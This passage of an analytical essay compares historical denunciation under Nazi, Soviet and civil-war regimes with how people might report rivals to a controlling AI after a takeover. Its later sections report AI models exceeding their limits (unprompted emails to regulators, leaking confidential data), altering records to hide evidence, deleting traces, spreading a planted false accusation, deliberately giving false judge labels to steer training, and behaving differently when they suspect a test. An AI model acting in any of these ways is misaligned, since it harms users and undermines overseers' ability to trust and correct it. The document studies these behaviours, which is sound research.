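Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are harder to explain. In 1937 no rival army held any part of Germany, yet people sent in thousands of reports of malicious gossip, and the Gestapo acted on many of them. Regional officials in the Soviet Union knew that peasants were using denunciations to pursue village feuds, but the historian Nérard found that people who made false denunciations under Stalin faced few or no consequences. Both states responded to denunciations, and people kept making them.

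Kalyvas could reply that his theory does not cover what these states did. It is about violence that deters people from helping a rival, and he regards the logic of state terror as fundamentally different. In a footnote he allows that an actor in full control may still imprison people, for purposes such as punishing crime. Many German cases fit this description because they ended in a warning or a prison sentence, but those of Herr Berthold and of Jews whom neighbours reported do not. In making this reply, Kalyvas would also concede that firm control does not, by itself, lead an authority to ignore malicious reports.

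A better explanation is that these states had created many more offences. Dörner describes how, within days of the Nazi takeover, exercising basic rights became a reportable crime. In 1942 a chemical worker in Halle quoted the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who had called grumbling the bowel movement of the soul. The worker added that anyone who grumbled would end up in prison gluing paper bags. A special court sentenced him to two and a half years, partly for this remark.

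Few Germans were helping a rival army in 1937, but a great many said something punishable. Dörner estimates that witnesses left hundreds of thousands of such remarks unreported. A person with a grudge therefore did not need to invent anything. If 24 of the 30 malicious reports from the fully controlled district had been about jokes that people really told, 25 of its 31 reports (81 percent) would have been true, even if the army checked none of them. Someone denouncing a Jew in hiding did not even need to report an offence, because the regime treated that person's existence as one.

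These reports also had some political use. Dörner found that people from Communist and Catholic circles were over-represented among those reported for malicious gossip, while Nazi Party members were under-represented. Even if most denouncers acted out of spite, they tended to report people the regime already distrusted.

The German state was also able to investigate. Every public authority and party organisation had to pass on what it learned about hostile behaviour, and the Gestapo then assessed each report, mainly on political grounds. It could drop a case as harmless, send it to the courts, or put the accused in a concentration camp. It could therefore accept a report without believing the denouncer. This explanation is weaker for the Soviet Union, where false accusers had so little to fear.

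Kalyvas's model suggests that an armed actor in full control of an area has one more reason to act on doubtful reports. Violence against innocent people harms an armed actor mainly because they may go over to the rival. An actor in full control has no rival nearby, so its mistakes do it less harm. Kalyvas notes that people resent pointless violence even when they have nowhere else to go, but a government may decide that it can live with their resentment. It then has little to gain and little to lose by acting on a report, and Kalyvas's prediction of little violence under full control holds only if the potential loss is larger than the gain. A government that imagines enemies everywhere will overestimate the gain, because it will treat a district with few enemies as though it had many.

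The prediction is therefore more convincing for an army that only wants to keep its enemy out of a village than for a state that wants to control what people say and whom they marry.

### How mistaken killings can still deter

An armed actor with poor information may still frighten people into obedience. The British concluded in 1921 that only one of the people the IRA had murdered as informers had told them anything, yet they considered the IRA's campaign against informers highly effective. Hart's findings in Cork are consistent with this. Observers have also described the Phoenix programme as both inaccurate and very effective.

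Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. If the contested district has 500 adults and the ten true reports cover all ten people who are helping the enemy, the army's first check exposes nine of those ten to punishment, along with six of the other 490 adults. Two in five of the victims are innocent, but helping the enemy still raises a person's risk of punishment from about 1 percent to 90 percent, which gives anyone who understands the odds a strong reason to obey.

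This can't explain Cork, where most real informers escaped punishment. Deterrence there must have depended on what people believed. Kalyvas argues that an armed actor needs a reputation for choosing its victims carefully, which he calls "credible selection". He gives three conditions under which it can keep that reputation despite many mistakes.

The armed actor needs local agents, because their presence suggests that it can find out who did what. Shining Path told Peruvians that it had "a thousand eyes and a thousand ears". The agents also have to prevent blatant mistakes, such as killing a man whom the whole village knows to be a loyal supporter. Helping the enemy must also be secret, so that neighbours can't be sure the victim was innocent. In parts of El Salvador, the rebels operated so discreetly that most undecided people could not tell whether the army's victims had worked with them.

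Under these conditions, people tend to assume that the victim had done something wrong. An Algerian recalled that he and others were surprised when the rebels killed certain people as traitors, but concluded that "they must have been, since the FLN executed them". Colombians often said that a murdered man had "something on his slate". The victim's family usually knows better, but it may be too frightened to speak, and others expect a family to protest whether or not the victim was guilty.

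Kalyvas considers it difficult in practice for an armed actor to kill people at random and pretend to have chosen them, even though this would in principle require the fewest resources. To make the pretence believable, the armed actor would have to build an expensive network of agents, who would then find some of the guilty.

Some of the evidence for credible selection is open to doubt. The judgements about the IRA and Phoenix come from officials and writers who could not measure how many people would otherwise have informed or helped the Vietcong. People may also call a victim guilty because saying otherwise is dangerous. When the Vietcong executed four people in one village as paid government agents, a resident said that nobody could tell whether the charge was true and nobody dared to speak. Those villagers may have obeyed out of fear without believing that the Vietcong chose its victims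 carefully. Kalyvas's argument requires at least that they believed obeying would make them safer.

### When the accused join the enemy

People who expect to be accused find that belief hardest to maintain. A farmer may think he has a 5 percent chance of dying if he stays at home and a 30 percent chance if he joins the rebels, so he stays. Then he learns that a neighbour has denounced him to the army, which kills half the people whose names it receives. He now has good reason to join the rebels, even if he dislikes them.

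A village chief in Vietnam described this happening. Corrupt officials extorted money, people made false denunciations, and the government arrested the victims and tortured them until they confessed. The chief said many people went over to the Vietcong without liking them, because they would have been arrested if they had stayed. The Guatemalan woman who joined the guerrillas for fear of *envidia* made a similar decision before anyone denounced her.

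People can escape in this way only if a rival organisation is close enough and willing to take them in. The Vietnamese villagers had one nearby, but a German whose wife denounced him in 1937 did not. A false accusation is therefore most likely to create a new enemy in contested areas, where armed actors are also least able to check it. The army may never learn of its mistake, because a man who flees to the rebels appears to confirm the charge against him. An officer who concludes that the tip was correct will trust the denouncer more next time.

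Other people may change sides too, once they see that innocence did not protect the victim. An Afghan villager told American troops that a rival tribe was falsely reporting Taliban activity in his village. He warned them not to repeat the mistake of the Russians, who he said had turned everyone against them by arresting the wrong people on the word of informers. He had an obvious interest in discrediting the rival tribe, and the soldiers could not easily tell whether he was telling the truth.

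Rebels can lose support in the same way. People in Vietcong areas complained about the killing of villagers everyone knew were innocent. The Vietnamese Communist Party had tightened its procedures for approving executions after 1954 because careless executions had harmed it so much in the war against the French. The Algerian rebels began to check denunciations more rigorously in 1957 and 1958, several years into their war, but the campaign that reportedly killed up to 3,000 people began at about the same time.

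## Whether people would report rivals to a controlling AI

Nobody has ever reported a rival to a controlling AI, meaning one that does not act for human interests and can reward and punish people over a wide area. Any answer about whether people would do so therefore relies on analogy with denunciations made to human powers.

Such a system might run a region's payments, electricity and police drones, and cut off anyone it suspects of planning to sabotage its data centres. A man who recently lost a boundary lawsuit might tell it that his neighbour has been asking where the cables run. He would be pleased to see the AI fail, but he hates his neighbour and can use it to hurt him.

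*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the usual argument that an AI might take this much power. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI with goals that humans do not share could have a reason to dominate them. Nobody knows how likely this is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be sure either that the danger was large or that there was none.

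People could use a controlling AI against their rivals only if they were still alive, quarrelling and able to contact it for months or years after it took over. This would be impossible if the AI killed everyone quickly. The AI would also have to act on what people told it, which it might have no need to do.

### Why a grudge might be enough

Nobody seems to have argued in detail that people would report private enemies to an AI, so the case for it has to come from the history of denunciation. Writers on rogue AI tend to imagine other kinds of human helpers. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, for instance, describes a British scenario paper in which terrorists or "AI sympathizers" set an AI loose.

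That history suggests that malicious denunciation takes only a few people with grudges, a power that will listen to them, and some confidence that the victim's family cannot retaliate. The accusers don't need to share the power's aims, just as the merchants of San Juan Cotzal didn't need to share the guerrillas' aims to bring them into a town feud.

A controlling AI might also be the only authority left. The man with the boundary dispute would ordinarily appeal to a higher court, but if the AI has replaced the courts, he has no one else to appeal to. Nérard's view that Soviet citizens turned to denunciation when other channels closed would apply even more strongly here. The man might think of his report as an ordinary complaint and be surprised to hear that he had sided with the AI.

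A controlling AI could receive many accusations even if very few people reported private enemies. Suppose the AI rules 100 million adults, and one in 10,000 reports a private enemy in a given year. That makes 10,000 accusations. If another 50,000 people help the AI for pay or protection, those with a grudge are only one in six of its helpers. The history of denunciation makes 10,000 accusations fairly plausible, but it gives much less reason to think that grudges would be people's main motive for helping an AI.

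### Reasons to refuse

Fear of a non-human ruler might keep people from reporting their rivals to it. *Misalignment or misuse?* notes that researchers tend to regard an AI takeover as an ethical catastrophe, especially if it deprived people of control over their future or of the capacity to lead flourishing lives. Someone who expects this may want the AI to know as little about them as possible. But fear can also lead people to denounce others, as it did with the conversos who named dead strangers to the Inquisition.

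Some people may not be especially afraid of a controlling AI. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. This is a rough research note, and Davidson considers AI takeover a serious risk, so he is not arguing for helping one. But someone living under a brutal government could reach a similar view on their own, and might expect to be better off under the AI.

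People might also unite against a takeover, since it would threaten everyone and reporting a neighbour could seem like betraying humanity. Foreign occupation, a common threat on a smaller scale, often failed to unite people in this way. In Ermioni, for example, the town's assembly voted to let the Germans deport fellow townspeople. Chimbal is a more hopeful example, if its residents told the truth.

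There is little experimental evidence on solidarity of this kind. The nearest may be *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, which used a game where group members contribute to a common fund and risk a shared loss if they give too little. Participants cooperated more when artificial agents played on their behalf. But these agents served the participants, the danger did not come from a machine, and players could not direct it at a particular member of the group.

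Another objection is that the AI might not keep its side of a bargain. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy AI that is stronger than humans and chooses between trading with them and stealing from them, with no third party to enforce agreements. The paper nevertheless argues that catastrophe is not inevitable, because a patient AI may pay in advance for goods it would otherwise steal. If so, an AI that wanted a steady supply of reports might have a reason to pay for them.

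Doubts about whether the AI will keep its promises should matter less to someone with a grudge than to someone hoping for a reward. A woman who helps the AI in return for a safe job needs it to keep its promise for years. The man with the boundary dispute gets what he wants on the day the drones take his neighbour away, and it makes little difference to him if the AI breaks its word afterwards. But if he is really after the neighbour's land, he needs the AI to let him keep it.

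A denouncer might also become the AI's next victim. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which is about people who use AI to seize power, warns that the new rulers could replace even their loyal supporters with AI systems. An AI ruling in its own right might need human supporters even less. But this danger should deter a denouncer only if making a report increases it. If he thinks the AI is 20 percent likely to kill him if he stays quiet and 22 percent likely if he draws attention to himself, the report adds two percentage points to his risk. Denouncers have sometimes misjudged this kind of risk. The woman in Düsseldorf who asked the Gestapo to deport her Jewish husband spent 21 days in jail herself.

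### Asking a machine to cheat

The best experiments on what people will ask of an AI concern small-scale dishonesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025) had Americans watch ten rolls of a die on a screen. Participants reported the number for each roll and earned that many cents. The rolls totalled 35, so a participant who reported ten sixes gained 25 cents by lying.

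Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others used a simple program. In the first study, with 597 people, the researchers decided who had to delegate. In the second study, with 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half used the program. The results of the two studies were almost the same.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
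|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest, which participants can avoid by turning the dial towards profit without ever telling the program to lie.

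A denouncer has to name someone, so a denunciation is more like writing a rule or a plain instruction than turning a dial, and the effect was smaller for rules and instructions. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from the AI than from the human. In a fourth study, based on tax evasion, participants intended to have 82.9 percent of their income declared when the agent was a machine and 85.0 percent when it was human.

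The dial would be a better comparison if a controlling AI accepted vague requests. A man could ask it to "keep my land safe" and leave it to work out that his neighbour was the problem. This would not count as a denunciation, because the man would have accused nobody, but his neighbour would still be arrested.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* also compared how often human and AI agents followed instructions to cheat. In the die game, human agents obeyed 42 percent of fully dishonest requests, even though they earned a bonus for obeying, while GPT-4 obeyed 93 percent. In the tax game, humans obeyed 26 percent and GPT-4 obeyed 61 percent. Someone who wants something shameful done may therefore find a machine more likely to comply than a person. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones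 may behave differently.

This differs greatly from reporting a neighbour. The participants gave orders to the machine, whereas a denouncer would be appealing to a machine that ruled him. Their lies in the die game took a few cents from the researchers, and in the tax game they reduced a donation to the Red Cross. The participants had no enemy to hurt, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no social component. They expect AI to increase unethical behaviour by lowering the barriers to it rather than by making people more malicious.

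The paper on the collective-risk game cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with another person, and dishonest people preferred the machine. Someone embarrassed to tell a police officer a spiteful story might likewise find it easier to type it into a form. But people may cheat a machine because they think it has no feelings to hurt, so the finding may not apply to reports that would hurt a neighbour.

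### Complaints as weapons

On online platforms, people already report named rivals to a partly automated system that can punish them. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) explains that when many users report a post, some platforms hide it until a moderator can review it. A group that dislikes someone can exploit this by reporting that person's posts in large numbers.

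Some of the motives are the same as those in Kalyvas's villages. *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) describes programs that send TikTok many complaints about one account. Under the download links, one anonymous user had written the words in the headline, and another wanted local classmates banned. It is less clear whether the programs worked. TikTok said that mass reporting did not make removal more likely, and a 14-year-old who wrote one of the programs agreed that it could not bring down a video that broke no rules. Other users claimed they could remove almost anything. Allen Polyakov, a gamer, told the paper that he won most of his appeals, but only after his videos had been down for two or three days and people had lost interest in them.

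Copyright complaints provide better numbers. Anyone can ask YouTube to remove a video through a public form. In the second half of 2023, YouTube's reviewers rejected the requests for 6.17 percent of the videos named in them as likely false claims of ownership. The share was 8.6 percent in the first half of 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, and still above 6 percent in 2025, according to its *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

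These figures count only the false claims that reviewers caught, and they don't separate private motives from others. YouTube mentions people who bully other creators or want to remove a competitor's videos, companies suppressing criticism, and political actors trying to censor speech. Attempted abuse was more than ten times as common on the public form as on YouTube's other removal tools, which fewer people can use. That fits the third view of denunciation, that an open invitation produces reports, but the difference may also arise because YouTube gives the other tools to people it has more reason to trust.

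Google's *Complaint* (2023) accuses two men in Vietnam, apparently connected with websites that sell printed T-shirts, of using at least 65 accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of which belonged to rival shops. In one notice the men supposedly claimed to represent Elon Musk and objected to a shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician" on it. Google had a reason to act on such notices without much checking, because American law can hold a search company liable if it ignores a valid one. The men never answered the lawsuit, so the US District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment against them in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), and nobody has tested Google's evidence in a trial.

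More recent allegations concern Ethiopia. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* describes how Adonay Berhane, a TikTok creator with 5.4 million followers, lost a large number of videos in March 2026 after a wave of rule violations appeared on his account. He and other creators blame coordinated reports, which are said to coincide often with competitive rivalries. TikTok told the Centre that this did not accurately describe how it works. The creators can't see who complained, so they may be blaming rivals for decisions that an algorithm made on its own.

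People also send false or coordinated reports for political reasons or money. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty* describes a network based in Pakistan that urged its members to report accounts critical of Islam and the Pakistani government. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* covers people who file such reports on Instagram for profit.

Most users of Yahoo Answers did not seem to misuse its reporting system, even though a false report carried no penalty. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compared the number of reports users made with the number that human inspectors upheld, and found that the two were closely correlated. This is good evidence against widespread lying but weaker evidence against malice, because a user can search a rival's posts for one that does break the rules and report it.

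Many people also don't bother to report. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites a 2023 British survey in which only 20 percent of internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. Reporting is quick and confidential, so fear of reprisal can't explain much of the low rate. The paper also finds that users favour their own group when they report abuse, which suggests that loyalty matters online as well.

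No known case of denunciation combines a deadly punishment with a ruler that isn't human. A complaint to TikTok can lose someone an audience or an income, but a complaint to a controlling AI could lead to his death. A teenager who would happily get a classmate banned may be horrified at the thought of getting him killed. The platforms' owners also answer to courts and customers, and filing a copyright complaint with them doesn't betray humanity. Denunciations in civil wars could be deadly, but the denouncers went to other human beings.

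### Three kinds of helper

People who helped a controlling AI against others could have different motives. An adherent wants the AI to win. He may believe that it will govern better than people do, or have grown so fond of an AI companion that he supports whatever goals it has. A reward-seeker expects the AI to win and wants a good position, or at least protection, when it does. A frightened person who names a stranger to save himself is also a reward-seeker, since he is thinking about what the AI will do to him. A score-settler only wants a rival hurt.

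All of them might send the same message about a neighbour and some cables. The table shows where their behaviour should differ.

| | Adherent | Reward-seeker | Score-settler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom he names | Anyone who resists the AI, perhaps even a friend | Whoever brings the largest reward, often a stranger | One or two people he knows well |
| The AI stops paying for names | Continues | Stops | Continues until the rival suffers |
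| The AI begins to lose | Continues | Stops or changes sides | Takes the accusation to the other side |
| The rival is loyal to the AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone unless a false charge pays | Invents something |

The predictions about whom people name come from Bergemann's comparison of volunteers with people under pressure. The bottom row is the most useful for telling adherents from score-settlers, because an adherent has no reason to report someone who serves the AI faithfully, but a score-settler does. The score-settler would presumably have reported the same man to the resistance if the resistance had been in charge. Jealous neighbours in Rwanda seem to have behaved this way.

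Most denouncers act only once, so there is no pattern to observe. The score-settler also has good reason to talk like an adherent, as Frau Hof tried to do when she added her husband's politics to a list of his beatings. Motives can also overlap. A man might expect the AI to win, want a better apartment, and have an old enemy who lives in the one he wants.

Researchers could still test part of this without a takeover, by having volunteers play an online game under a ruler that fines anyone reported for breaking its rules. Earlier in the game, another player would have taken money from each participant. The researchers could vary whether reporting earned a bounty and whether participants believed the ruler was a person or an AI that meant to keep everyone's winnings in the end. If participants mostly reported the player who had robbed them, even without a bounty, and did so just as often under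 the hostile AI, that would give some direct support to the idea of the score-settler. A sharp fall in reports under the AI would favour solidarity or distrust as the explanation. Either result would be limited evidence, because participants would be playing for small sums and could quit at any time.

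## What a controlling AI would do with private accusations

Suppose the man who lost the boundary lawsuit tells a controlling AI that his neighbour has been asking where its cables run. The AI could ignore him if its cameras, messages and payment records already give it more information about the neighbour than he can. It could need his report if the neighbour talked in a field where nothing was recording. It could arrest the neighbour despite knowing the man is lying, if it gains more from setting people against one another than it loses by punishing someone harmless.

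### Cameras and neighbours

An army depends on denouncers to report what its soldiers can't see, but an AI that ran the phones and the banks would have its own record of where people went, what they wrote and whom they paid. Secret police have collected such records too, but never had enough officers to read them all, which an AI might be able to do. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on how AI systems could report misconduct, says that AI agents inside the companies that develop them can already read files and office chat, and that monitoring systems can read the logs of human users and other AI systems.

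China still relies heavily on people for surveillance, although it is famous for its surveillance technology. In *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei (2023) describes Chinese surveillance as above all labour-intensive. WBUR (2024), introducing an interview with him, put the number of citizen informers at 16 million, a little over 1 percent of the population. China Books Review's *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024) also identifies informers and state workers as the system's real advantage.

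Whether an AI would need as many people as China does depends on why China needs them. A sufficiently capable AI could do without most of them if they mostly do work that machines cannot yet do, such as interpreting camera footage, but not if they mostly hear things that no device picks up. Pei's figure is also for informers, whom a state can recruit and direct. An AI that needed human observers could hire informers too, so it would not have to rely on people who happened to hate a neighbour.

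Monitoring everyone also produces many false suspects when real opponents are few. Suppose an AI rules 100 million adults, of whom 1,000 are planning sabotage. Its monitoring flags 90 percent of the saboteurs and one in every 1,000 harmless people, which comes to 900 saboteurs and about 100,000 harmless people. Meanwhile, 10,000 people falsely accuse a private enemy, and neighbours truthfully report 100 of the saboteurs.

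| Whom the AI suspects | Saboteurs | Harmless people | Share who are saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the monitoring picks out | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Everyone a neighbour reports | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Only people who appear in both groups | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Neither surveillance nor denunciation is much use alone, but they are very accurate when both identify the same person, although an AI that acted only on those matches would miss 910 of the 1,000 saboteurs. An AI with good surveillance might therefore still use denunciations as an easy way to check its suspicions.

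The bottom row assumes that malicious accusers choose their victims without considering what the monitoring flags. People who learn what it flags can accuse a rival who already fits that description, much as a denouncer in Punjab could pick a rival with a beard. If one in ten of the malicious accusers does this, about 1,000 more harmless people end up in the bottom row, and the share of saboteurs falls to 8 percent.

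A better reason for the AI to listen to neighbours is that its opponents would adapt. Once people knew it read their messages, anyone planning sabotage would stop writing about it and discuss it in person instead. The AI would then have the fewest records on the people it was most trying to find. The only evidence of a plan might be the memory of a friend who was told about it.

But the AI would have nothing to check such a report against. The only evidence that the neighbour asked about the cables in a field would be the word of a man who recently lost a lawsuit to him. The AI could treat the report as a lead and watch the neighbour more closely, which would eventually clear him if he had done nothing punishable. But if its rules were as broad as Nazi Germany's, it would find an offence by almost anyone it watched closely, including most people reported out of spite.

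### What cheaper checks could change

In the example of a district under full control, where only one of 31 reports was true, only 13 percent of the people the army punished after its check were guilty. An AI could improve the check by comparing each report with location records, messages and payments, which would take it seconds, and by looking up the accuser as well. A Greek committee member ignored a young man's accusations because he happened to know about the girl. An AI would know about most such quarrels, including the boundary lawsuit.

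The AI could not tell from the lawsuit whether the neighbour had asked about the cables, because people with grudges sometimes tell the truth, as somebody did in Telavåg. An AI that trusts records also gives people a reason to forge them. Today, the Düsseldorf man who hid a Communist leaflet in his lover's sofa could send a message from her husband's phone or fake a recording of the husband's voice.

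The table shows what an AI might gain and lose in the same district. The AI's check passes 99 percent of true reports and 1 percent of ordinary false ones, but planted evidence passes as easily as real evidence.

| Check | Share of those punished who are guilty |
|---|---|
| The army's check | 13% |
| The AI's check | 77% |
| The AI's check, if 3 of the 30 false accusers plant evidence | 23% |
| The AI's check, if 10 of them do | 9% |

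Three competent forgers are enough to undo most of the improvement. Even without them, nearly one in four of the people punished would be innocent, because the district has so few real opponents, and no check can change that.

The AI might be able to reduce the number of false accusations by reliably catching and punishing the people who make them. With five false reports instead of 30, even the army's crude check would be right 47 percent of the time. But the threat of punishment would also silence honest people who lack proof, which matters most for things said offline.

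An AI can also make a false accusation without a human accuser. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists an incident in which the assistant Copilot falsely described a journalist as a child molester and a fraudster. A second AI could check the first one's findings, but it might make the same mistake if both came from the same model.

### Tests of AI systems that report wrongdoing

Researchers have tested what AI systems do when they come across evidence of a crime. In most of these tests, the AI is the denouncer and the authorities are human, so the results are only indirect evidence of how an AI would treat accusations made to it.

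The best-known example comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a safety report) for its AI model Claude Opus 4. Testers had the model work as an assistant in a simulated pharmaceutical company, with access to email and instructions to act boldly in service of its values. It found documents about a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. Asked a simple, only loosely related question, it emailed American regulators and copied in a news organisation before the user could intervene. The card says the model often takes such bold actions under instructions like these, and warns that they could misfire if someone gave it incomplete or misleading information.

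The card also counts 58 cases, in 414 transcripts of automated tests, in which Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. The count for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 45. These counts don't measure how often the models reported wrongdoing, because they include many kinds of action and many of the tests involved no wrongdoing.

The developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, a test that measures how often AI models report wrongdoing. According to dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion*, models receive four increasingly incriminating documents from a fictional firm that is falsifying drug trials. Simon Willison describes how another AI model can then check the logs for attempts to contact government agencies or the media. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reports that in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 contacted the government in 100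 percent of runs and the media in 80 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the models least likely to contact anyone.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced a tool for automated testing, used instructions that were less leading. The models had routine tasks, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the evidence was buried in the files. The main result, according to The Decoder, was that a model's decision to report depended heavily on how much autonomy it had and whether the organisation's leaders were complicit. Some models reported acts that the files explicitly described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic takes this to suggest that models respond partly to narrative patterns. If so, a malicious denouncer might succeed by describing a cover-up.

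*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent rates. In its scenario, a model works as an office assistant called Atlas at an AI company that is about to publish a false safety claim. The model finds test results that contradict the claim, and its managers tell it to drop the matter. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. In nine of the 260 runs, the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three runs, six models did so once, and six never did.

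The 100 percent and 3 percent figures come from different scenarios, instructions and models, so they don't show that the rate fell. Small changes in these conditions greatly affect the results. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a company founder asks for help in misleading his investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered records in a way that could hide evidence against him in 13 of 20 runs, but in some runs it warned his lawyer or investors without telling him. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes AI agents that covered up fraud and violent crime when a company's interests conflicted with the law.

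In all the reporting scenarios, the documents were accurate within the story. The tests therefore measure what a model does about wrongdoing it has good reason to believe in, but don't estimate how often it would act on a lie.

They are also a poor guide to a system that seeks power, because such a system would have reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from transcripts in which the model never wrote that it might be in a test, but a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. They cite an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of such awareness raised its blackmail rate in one scenario from 0 to about 7 percent.

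### Planted accusations and private enemies

In one case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers planted a false accusation. Someone impersonated the owner of an AI agent called Ash and told it, in a made-up emergency, that a named man had committed a very serious act. Ash replied, "Understood. Acting immediately." It emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list and others, and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post failed only because Ash's account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

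This case involves one agent on one occasion, and the agent acted because it thought its owner had given the order. A controlling AI would have no owner, and a neighbour's accusation would carry much less authority than an owner's order. Still, the impostor got the agent to spread an innocent man's name widely without giving it any evidence.

AI agents also give in to false accusations against themselves. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes tests in which someone wrongly blames an agent for a fault, and the agent can't see the evidence that would clear it. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence, but agents sometimes damage correct work trying to fix a fault that isn't there. An AI that treated reports about neighbours this way would be easy for accusers to exploit. But the weakness may come from training models to please the people they work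 for, and a controlling AI might not have it.

Some current models will help a user against a private enemy without being deceived. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a man asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to search his ex-wife's old files, still on his laptop, for anything useful in their settlement. The model's reasoning included the possibility that this was unethical, but it compiled a summary of her assets and medical liabilities and, at his request, deleted the traces. *The Dictatorship Eval* includes requests to build a mass surveillance system and to use customers' data to find and target a company's critics. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many of the eval's direct requests, while Grok and DeepSeek refused relatively few.

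In these examples the AI serves the person with the grudge, but a controlling AI would act on the same request only if doing so advanced its own goals.

### Accepting a lie on purpose

A controlling AI might accept accusations it knew to be false, because neighbours who fear one another's reports are less likely to organise. French officers in Algeria encouraged suspicion among the rebels for much the same reason. The accuser would also have a reason to want the AI to stay in power. It would hold a record of what he did, and if it fell, his victim's family might read that record, as many East Germans read their Stasi files.

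Punishing people on false accusations could weaken deterrence only slightly. If the AI punished all 10,000 people falsely accused each year in a population of 100 million, an obedient person's yearly risk of punishment would be 0.01 percent, which is too low to make obedience pointless. But successful accusations would encourage more people to make them. If one person in 100 falsely accused someone each year, the average risk would be 1 percent, and it would be much higher for anyone with a known enemy.

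A weakness of the argument is that the policy's benefit and cost both depend on how much control the AI has. An AI with complete control loses little by acting on false accusations, because its victims have no rival to join, but it also gains little by dividing people who pose little threat even when united. If people could still resist, dividing them would be more useful, but those it punished unjustly could join a rival. The policy makes most sense for an AI that rules firmly but still needs people to repair its power stations, when those people might strike. The AI also has little reason to prefer false accusations as a way of binding accusers to it, because true ones would bind them almost as well.

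Lynch and colleagues found some evidence that an AI will knowingly give a false verdict because of the verdict's consequences. They had models judge 18 transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to maintain a system for monitoring citizens. The judges only had to record whether the AI had followed its instructions, and it plainly had not. When the researchers told the judges that developers would use a "non-compliant" label to train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 percent of cases. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 percent. When it could decline to answer, it still gave the wrong label in 17 percent of cases.

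Models from other companies gave the wrong label far less often, in 1 to 14 percent of cases, but the researchers had picked transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about. The judges were also protecting the accused, whereas a controlling AI would be condemning someone innocent. Still, a controlling AI that can see the truth may likewise report something else because it prefers the result, and outsiders could not easily tell it from one that had been fooled.

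### Talking people into accusing others

A controlling AI could try to persuade people to make accusations instead of waiting for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to human typing speed and message length did.

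The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims an AI can make, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when slowed down. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both were about equally persuasive. An AI with access to someone's records could make dozens of claims about him, most of which his neighbour couldn't check.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to act. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

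When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision to donate was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring for denunciation than for politics, because a voter has to stay persuaded until election day, but someone can send a message reporting a neighbour before the effect wears off.

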